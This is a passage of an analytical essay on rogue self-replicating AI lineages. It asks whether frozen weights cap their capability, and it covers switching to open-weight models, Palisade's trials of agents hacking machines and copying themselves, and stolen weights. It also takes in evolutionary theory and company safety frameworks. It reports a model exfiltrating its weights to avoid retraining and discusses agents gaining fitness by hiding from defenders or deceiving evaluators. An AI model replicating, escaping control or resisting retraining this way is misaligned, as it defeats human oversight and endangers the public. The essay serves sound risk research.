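With s = 10 and τ = 0.8, the gap is 13 points. So the frozen lineage catches up only through improvements that don't work on other weights. If the stronger model also finds better improvements, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote skills for smaller models, the gap could be more than 15 points.

The length of tasks that models can complete is a more concrete measure than index points. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 Mozilla report that fitted curves to METR's data on task length. Mozilla estimated that closed models can handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours and that this length doubles every 5.5 months. Open models were about 4.4 months behind. At that doubling rate, the frontier would handle tasks about four and a half times as long after a year. A lineage whose weights were frozen at the start of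 that year would need its scaffold to increase its task length by the same factor to keep up.

Mozilla also estimated that open models double their task length every 3.9 months. If the trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, so it is safer not to extend the curves very far. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

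The stepwise gains from switching models continue only as long as developers keep publishing stronger weights. If all developers stopped, a switching lineage would keep the best model it had saved and become a fixed-weight or fine-tuning lineage. This limit on a rogue population is unusual because it depends mainly on decisions by companies and governments, and very little on what the agents do.

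### Weights that a lineage can obtain but not run

The strongest open models are very large. According to Tom's Hardware, the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's report lists a configuration of 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) for serving it. Mozilla describes such models as open but says most people who have them can't run them. None of the 133,000 groups of hijacked television boxes in Anthropic's estimate could run Kimi K3, though all of them could download it.

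A lineage with limited hardware would lose more capability from being unable to run larger open models than from the lag between open and closed models. On the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index that Mozilla used, the best open model scored three points below the best closed one. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below.

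A lineage limited to poor hardware would be less capable, but it could still improve by switching models, because small models improve too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. On the earlier assumption, a one-year lag equals 15 points, so a lineage on consumer cards would stay about 15 points below the frontier. That is level with a frozen lineage that started at the frontier a year ago, but the lineage on consumer cards would not keep falling further behind. Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 implies an even shorter lag.

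Compression also reduces the memory needed to run a model. Weights are normally stored in two bytes each, so GLM-5.2's 744 billion weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes. CAISI ran a version with one byte per weight, which needs half the memory, and still reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks.

Larger models also take longer to copy. Over a link of one gigabit per second, a model of 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes and Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours. Suppose that, including setup time, a lineage running the smaller model doubles every hour and one running Kimi K3 doubles every four hours, and that both have unlimited machines. After twelve hours, a single agent running the smaller model would have become 4,096 agents, while one running Kimi K3 would have become 8. The smaller model would be much fitter even if the larger one could do harder tasks, so a population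 that can switch weights may not switch to the strongest ones it could run.

### What Palisade's copies ran on

No experiment has followed a lineage through a series of upgrades, but one study covers parts of the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports Palisade Research's replication trials, which tested whether agents could break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and start a working copy of a model there. The results below are for open-weight models, which copied their own weights, and exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

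| Model | Chips it ran on | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The number after the dash is the model's size in billions of weights, and the A100 is older and slower than the H100. Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model from the previous series more than four times its size. When Air and colleagues let copies of the larger model attack further machines, its success rate fell to 9% on the second machine and 6% on the third. A lineage that switched from the 122B model to the 27B one would have needed less memory and copied itself more successfully.

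This comparison isn't entirely fair, since the two models ran in different harnesses. The 27B model also needs less memory but does more arithmetic, because it uses all its weights for every token while the 122B model uses only about 10 billion. The two 35B models make a better comparison because they ran on the same chip and in the same harness. The older one gained full control of the target in 36% of runs but never produced a working copy, while the newer one gained control in 81% and produced four copies. With so few copies, the difference could be luck, since all four would come from the newer model about 9% of the time if the two were equally good. Still, both comparisons point in the same direction as Epoch AI's much larger body of data.

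Air and colleagues also tested closed models, which had no access to their own weights and so installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). The descendants ran on different weights from the founder's, so in a narrow sense these agents switched weights in a single generation.

They switched to weaker weights, though. Suppose an agent running on Opus 4.6, which has an 81% success rate, makes one attempt, and any copy it produces also makes one. If the copy were as capable as its founder, the chance of reaching a second generation would be 0.81 × 0.81, or about 66%. If the copy ran on Qwen3.5-122B, which has a 19% success rate, the chance would be 0.81 × 0.19, or about 15%. A lineage that escapes from a strong closed model may have to start out much less capable than its founder and regain capability by switching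 to successively stronger open-weight models.

In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. Choosing a newer model from the same site would be a small further step, but Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent would take it.

Each target also needed chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues expect finding such vulnerable machines on the real internet to be the main obstacle. The prompt told the agents to replicate, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out, so the trials measured their ability to replicate, not whether they would do so without being told.

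### An old scaffold on new weights

The coding agent's notes and tools developed around how one model behaves, so they may contain reminders that a new model doesn't need or omit advice that it does. On mathematics benchmarks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a short prompt from the model's developer that specified the answer format. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. A whole scaffold written for another model could lower performance more than one missing prompt did.

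The loss could hide the benefit of switching. Suppose the coding agent scores 60 with its old weights. The new weights would score 65 with a scaffold that suits them, but they lose 7 points in the old scaffold and score only 58. A lineage that compares the old and new weights on the first day will keep the old ones. To gain the 5 points, it would have to run a worse agent while it rewrites the scaffold, or pay for some agents to rewrite it while the others continue to earn.

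But a misfit is more likely to delay a switch than to prevent it. If the lineage skips this release, the next one might score 72 with a suitable scaffold and 65 with the old one, and even 65 is an immediate improvement on 60. Ordinary software tools will mostly work with any model. A lineage can also keep its old weights until it has confirmed that the new ones work well, if it has room to store both.

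### Whether it is still the same lineage

Copies that share their founder's weights also share the dispositions its training produced. After a switch, only the inherited files can carry the lineage's aims, and the new model's dispositions come from its own developer. The new model might refuse an instruction to earn money and make more copies, which would end its branch however capable it is. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time in the first stage, Qwen3.6-27B refused 19% of the time, and Qwen3.6-35B never refused. The wording of the task also affected refusals, so the same model could refuse under one set of inherited instructions and comply under another.

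A successor could also follow its notes and still change what the lineage does. Given the instruction "keep the servers paid for", one model might look for legitimate work and another might steal. Air and colleagues note that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. A lineage able to do this could in principle also adjust its successor's other dispositions, but it would then need chips and fine-tuning skill that it wouldn't need if it just downloaded a finished model.

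A founder with aims of its own might foresee that a more capable AI may not share them. Its developers faced much the same problem when they built it. The founder might therefore decide not to switch, and the lineage would keep its fixed weights by choice. We have no evidence about how common such caution would be. A founder that only follows its instructions might never consider the risk.

The definition used here requires only that copying links the agents, so a lineage that replaces its weights is still the same lineage as long as the successor receives files copied from its predecessor. Measured by size, though, almost nothing of the predecessor survives. The case resembles a firm that replaces all its employees in one day, with the new ones taking over its records, bank account and unfinished projects. Most people would probably call it the same firm, but they would be less sure if the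 new employees ignored the records and went into another business.

A practical test would be to start the new model twice, once with the inherited files and once with blank ones. If it continues the old projects and keeps copying itself only when it has the files, the lineage continues through them. If it behaves the same way both times, the founder has launched a different AI. In Palisade's runs with closed models, the copies inherited a harness and a prompt, but nobody tested how much of their behavior depended on these.

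Whether the successor counts as the same lineage matters for predicting a lineage's goals, but it matters little for how capable rogue AI could become, since a defender has to deal with the successor either way. Switching could also make unrelated lineages more alike. If many of them moved to the same open-weight model, they would differ only in their files and would share that model's blind spots, including any that defenders had learned to exploit.

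### Stolen weights

A lineage with stolen weights could in principle start out as capable as the best closed models. Air and colleagues say a rogue frontier system would face extra barriers, because it would have to get its weights out of the company or recreate them, and the largest models may require specialised hardware. They add that these barriers could weaken, for example if the system trains a smaller model to imitate itself or switches to another model. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after being trained on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The situation was artificial and gave the model an opportunity to do this, so the result is evidence about its inclination under unusual conditions, but very little evidence about whether real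 security would hold.

The advantage of a single theft would also wear off. If open models are four to seven months behind, they will match the stolen model within about that time, and the lineage would then do better to download one. Stealing an unreleased model would give a longer lead. To stay at the frontier, the lineage would have to steal every new generation, from companies that had probably improved their security after the first theft.

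### Hosted models that change beneath a replicator

A prompt-only replicator can use the best closed model that its provider sells. It avoids the lag of open-weight models and needs no hardware of its own. When the provider upgrades the model behind the service, every copy improves at once without doing anything. On the earlier figures, using the best closed model puts the replicator 5 to 8 points above a lineage that runs the best open weights itself.

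A lineage that uses a provider's model has no control over the change, though. The new model may suit its notes less well or refuse instructions that the old one followed, and the lineage can't go back if the provider has retired the old one. A bad upgrade at the provider affects every copy that uses the service, whereas in a lineage that owns its weights, a bad switch ends one branch while the others continue. AISI makes the same contrast for ordinary users, who can depend on open weights because no provider can alter or discontinue them, whereas the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model.

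Many companies also host open-weight models, which gives a replicator an option between the two. It could call a model as large as Kimi K3 without owning any chips, and if one host cut it off, it could look for another that offers the same weights. It would be harder to shut down, but it would be subject to the open-weight lag. Its running costs might also be lower. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack of 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. A replicator that has to live on what it earns might well choose the cheapest of these, even though it could switch to a more capable model by changing the address it sends requests to.

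## Which case limits a rogue population

A rogue population could contain lineages of every kind. Some might run a small model on hijacked devices, others might rent chips for training, and a few might download each new open-weight model. What matters for the population's capability is its best member, since a dangerous task needs only one agent that can complete it. If lineage i has the ceiling Vᵢ*(t) at time t, and the lineages don't combine their work, the population's ceiling is

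max Vᵢ*(t), over all lineages i that survive at time t

A rogue population's maximum capability is that of its most capable lineage, so adding one strong lineage can raise it, no matter how many weak ones there are. Fixed weights therefore limit the whole population only if no surviving lineage can fine-tune its weights or switch to stronger ones.

### The best-placed lineage

Fixed weights do not limit the population if three premises are true:

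1. At least one lineage trains or replaces its weights.
2. Its new weights have a higher ceiling than those of every fixed-weight lineage.
3. It survives long enough to use them.

Switching may be rare, and defenders may stop most of the lineages that try it. Suppose that one lineage in 20 ever tries, and that defenders shut down nine in ten of those. A given lineage then switches and survives with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. With n independent lineages, the chance that at least one succeeds is

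1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The chance that at least one lineage switches successfully is about 10% for 20 lineages, 78% for 300 and over 99% for 1,000. So even if switching is rare and risky, at least one success is likely in a large population.

However, the lineages might not be independent. If they all run the same model and it tends to refuse instructions to install a successor, they may all keep running that model. A single new defence, such as identity checks on everyone who rents powerful chips, could also stop all of them. Downloading a public model is hardly suspicious, but renting the hardware to run a large one involves an account and payments that a provider can examine. We have no measurements of how often providers would notice a rogue lineage.

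The second premise can be false for a while even if switching is common. A lineage with stolen frontier weights could keep them and still be the most capable in the population for the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up.

The third premise may fail if more capable agents copy themselves more slowly. Suppose that the number of agents running a small model doubles every day, while the number running a larger model grows by 50%. Starting from one agent each, after 20 days there would be about a million agents with the small model and 3,300 with the larger one. The larger model would run in only 0.3% of the population, but it would still determine the maximum capability. If both kinds compete for the same 10,000 machines, though, only about 32 agents would run the larger model after 20 days. After 40 days the expected number would be 0.1, so the more capable lineage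 would probably have died out.

The two kinds would compete less if they used different machines. Agents on television boxes, for example, don't take anything from a lineage that rents servers. All three premises seem likely to be true of a large and varied population, as long as developers keep publishing stronger weights. They are much less certain for a few dozen lineages that descend from one escape.

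### Harris's theory of self-designing AIs

One might expect competition to push a population towards its most capable lineages. Fisher proved roughly this kind of result in biology. Without mutation, a population's mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If half the population has fitness 1 and half has 3, the mean is 2, the variance is 1, and the next generation's mean is 2.5.

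Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows why this result need not apply to AIs that design their descendants. Mutation complicates the result even for organisms, because a population does best where mutations do little harm. In one of his examples, fitness forms a peak around the best combination of traits. With two traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports a long-run growth factor of 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide supports 0.90. By analogy, a lineage that rewrites its notes carelessly might end up with a mediocre scaffold that tolerates mistakes instead of an excellent one that a single bad edit can ruin.

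For self-designing AIs, Harris replaces random mutation with an infinite tree of programs. Program m designs program n with probability Qₙₘ, and its fitness fₘ is the amount of computing that humans allocate to its descendants. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m at time t, the next generation contains

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

No program ever recurs, because each design leads further along the tree.

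Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, and their fitnesses are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Fitness then falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there are no alternatives to select. A lineage that fine-tuned each generation on worse data than the last and kept no older copies would be in this position.

A program's long-run success depends on all its descendants. Harris measures it by the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which the descendants multiply each generation. Suppose one lineage grows by 20% per generation. Another shrinks by 10% per generation for ten generations, perhaps because its old scaffold doesn't suit its new weights, and then grows by 50% per generation. The second lineage overtakes the first in generation 23. But Harris treats populations as continuous quantities. If the second lineage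 started as a single agent, it would shrink to about a third of an agent before recovering, so in reality it would quite likely die out.

### When fitness does reach its maximum

Harris proves that fitness converges to its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only locked copies.

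Suppose the maximum fitness is 2 and η is 10%. Locked copies of the best program double every generation. Unlocked programs can multiply by at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, because a tenth of their offspring become locked. If both groups start at the same size, the locked group is about 194 times as large after 50 generations. The population eventually consists almost entirely of locked copies with fitness close to the maximum.

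A weaker condition is that every program has at least a 10% chance of producing a descendant that is at least as fit. Fitness may then keep fluctuating, and Harris proves only that its long-run geometric mean can't fall below η times the maximum, or 0.2 in this example. A rogue lineage with a growth factor of 0.2 would lose four fifths of its members in every generation.

Rogue lineages plausibly have an upper limit on fitness, since copying takes time and the number of machines is finite. Locked copies are also possible, because software can copy itself exactly. But a locked agent and its descendants can never edit their notes or tools, so a fixed-weight lineage that keeps rewriting its scaffold is not locked in Harris's sense.

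The proof also assumes that each locked copy keeps its fitness forever. Locking preserves success in Harris's model, but on the open internet it could easily destroy a rogue lineage, because a provider that learns to recognise one copy can close the accounts of all the others, and locked agents can't change in response.

Weight switching fits the theory poorly as well. Harris notes that the tree rules out merging codebases and reusing parts of earlier systems, but a weight-switching lineage combines its own files with a model somebody else built. The theorem also concerns the best fitness the lineage can reach, without establishing how high that is or whether new weights would raise it.

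The result also concerns fitness rather than capability. Harris defines fitness by the resources an agent obtains for its descendants, so the mathematics would apply equally if a rogue agent obtained them by fraud.

Harris considers a case in which humans decide which AIs may reproduce, and deceiving those humans helps an AI reproduce. Fitness is then the sum of the contributions from capability and deception. If the two evolve independently, both reach their maximum. A rogue lineage has no human evaluators, but hiding from defenders could play a similar role to deceiving them.

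Rogue agents have limited budgets, so spending more on hiding may leave less for capability. If one design gets 5 units of fitness from capability and 1 from hiding, while another gets 3 and 4, the less capable design is fitter, with a total of 7 against 6. Harris's result applies only where there are no such trade-offs, so his theory gives no reason to expect that a typical rogue agent will approach its capability ceiling. The theory also concerns the typical member of a population, whereas the danger may come from a rare one.

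### Three imaginary lineages over a year

The three lineages below are hypothetical, but they are based on figures from experiments and estimates. Suppose all three start on the same day and survive for a year.

The household lineage runs a fixed model of 26 billion parameters on groups of 15 television boxes. Speed limits it first, because by Zhou and Freeman's measurements one group would need most of the year to write 10 million tokens. That is the lower of the budgets that AISI's tests allowed for a single simulated attack. Inherited notes could help the lineage set up new devices, as they did in Zhou and Freeman's study. On harder work, its weights would probably also hold it back, since in experiments such as Xue and Yang's, better instructions barely helped a small model with spreadsheets. That model was much smaller than the lineage's, so the effect of the weights is uncertain.

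The training lineage rents 40 H100 chips for the year, for about a million dollars, and keeps fine-tuning the model it started with. It could complete about 36 training runs like DeepSWE's, but it would probably run out of good data and reliable checks first. DeepSWE's gain suggests that the lineage could improve considerably at programming, but OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible suggests that a well-trained model has less to gain from further training.

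Repeated training could also undo earlier progress. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that SEAL, the system that writes its own fine-tuning data, got worse at earlier tasks as its changes accumulated. They describe this interference as a separate limit from fixed weights. No experiment has followed a rogue-like agent through 36 rounds of training itself, so any figure for its total gain would be a guess.

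The switching lineage rents one server and adopts the best open-weight model that fits on it, so its capability depends on which models developers publish and how much memory the server has. If small and large open models improve at similar rates, the lineage could gain about 15 points on Epoch AI's index over the year. The evidence for the models' progress is good, because several organisations have measured it independently. But there is only weak evidence that a lineage would manage the upgrades, since Palisade's agents copied themselves but never moved to a series of stronger models.

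After a year, the switching lineage would probably be the most capable overall, although the training lineage might lead in programming. The household lineage could have far more members than the other two without affecting the population's maximum capability. If a provider closed the switching lineage's account in the ninth month, that maximum would fall to the level of the next-best lineage.

The training lineage could also avoid much of its work by downloading a better model. Its 40 chips have about 3.2 terabytes of memory in total, roughly twice the size of GLM-5.2's weights. A lineage with enough hardware for serious fine-tuning can therefore usually switch to a stronger model and fine-tune that instead. The supply of open weights, together with access to hardware, is thus a more important limit on the population than fine-tuning alone.

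### Are frozen weights reassuring?

Frozen weights are reassuring when a lineage can't change them. An agent on a television box, for example, can't train its model there, and it has a ceiling V*(W) under any realistic budget. Defenders who know which open-weight model the lineage runs can also test an identical copy in a laboratory for mistakes that its members share. But frozen weights are a poor reason for confidence about a whole population, because some lineages may have better hardware or acquire it later.

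Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take a middle position. They accept the eventual ceiling, but progress can speed up again below it, so they want auditors to track whether the scaffold is extending what the agent can do, as well as whether the weights have changed. An agent that writes new tools and keeps them deserves more concern than one that only makes more attempts with the same tools. Such an audit would produce some false alarms, because a scaffold can expand without bringing continued large gains. The audit should also cover the agent's tests, because an agent that can rewrite them might raise its score without improving.

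The audit needs a record of the scaffold. Inspect, AISI's testing framework, keeps the tools, control steps and software environment in files that an auditor can compare. However, it measures performance task by task, and its standard record doesn't show whether the agent extended its abilities during the run. The experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed would show whether this gap matters. If extra tools never increased the number of tasks the agent can solve at all, an auditor who checked only the model would miss nothing. Nobody has run the experiment yet, so the case for auditing scaffolds is plausible but unproven.

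The audit would be most useful while a company still controls the agent, because a rogue lineage won't submit its scaffold for inspection. The company could use the audit to estimate how capable the agent's descendants could become with the same weights. Once a lineage is rogue, a provider that hosts the model for a prompt-only replicator can still see the instructions it sends, and investigators may recover files from seized servers.

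A third position is that the fixed-weight case hardly matters because stronger weights will become available. This seems mostly right for the maximum capability of a large population over a year or more, since a lineage that switches to stronger weights can use better scaffolds too. But the fixed-weight case still matters in the first weeks after an escape, for lineages on poor hardware, and for all lineages if developers stop publishing stronger models. Most of the agents that defenders face could also have fixed weights.

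### When companies reassess their models

The main safety frameworks take scaffolds into account when companies test a model. They are less clear about whether a better scaffold should lead to a new test.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since 8 July, requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy has no explicit trigger for scaffold changes. Anthropic could arguably apply the 30-day rule to an existing internal model after a large enough improvement, but only if someone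 noticed the improvement.

The regular reports would eventually show such a change, but an agent that rewrites itself could change a lot in six months. In the AIDE² experiment, a research agent adopted seven improvements in eight days.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a different Anthropic rule as current. Under that rule, a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of accumulated improvements leads to a new assessment. The 2026 policy lists this rule only among past changes, under October 2024. Their general point still holds, because the present rules depend on the calendar and on judgements about models.

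OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to counting scaffold changes. As Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote it, the framework covers any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. A new scaffold could therefore require an assessment even if the weights stay the same, but OpenAI decides what counts as substantial. The framework also treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds keep improving.

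One of the framework's "Critical" thresholds for cybersecurity is defined for a model with tools, which would have to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework is still in use. When OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in May, it said the older document remained the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level.

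The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took effect in April 2026. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Google DeepMind tests models with suitable scaffolds and extra computation, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with them. But it reassesses a model after a round of further training, and a scaffold that improved later would not prompt a new assessment.

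Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a separate threshold for rogue replication. Anthropic had one until October 2024, when it decided that the abilities it had first considered did not require its stronger protections. OpenAI lists autonomous replication as a research category, meaning it studies the risk but has not set levels that would require particular safeguards. Each company's safety framework applies only to its own models. Once a lineage has escaped with open weights, no company has to reassess it each time it acquires a better tool.

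### More agents with the same capability

A population can become more dangerous without any member becoming more capable. OpenAI allows for this in its definition of autonomous replication, which includes illegal activities that together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

If each agent caused $100,000 of damage a year through simple fraud, two million agents would cause $200 billion a year, even if none were more capable than the first. At the same rate, the 133,000 groups of television boxes in the earlier estimate would cause about $13 billion, although that figure is probably too high because they run slowly.

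The damage wouldn't keep rising in proportion to the number of agents, because they would compete for the same victims and attract more attention. Agents with the same weights would also tend to make the same mistakes, so one good fraud filter might stop most of them. But the victims' banks and email providers would have to adopt it before the population grew very large, and a fixed capability ceiling doesn't slow that growth.
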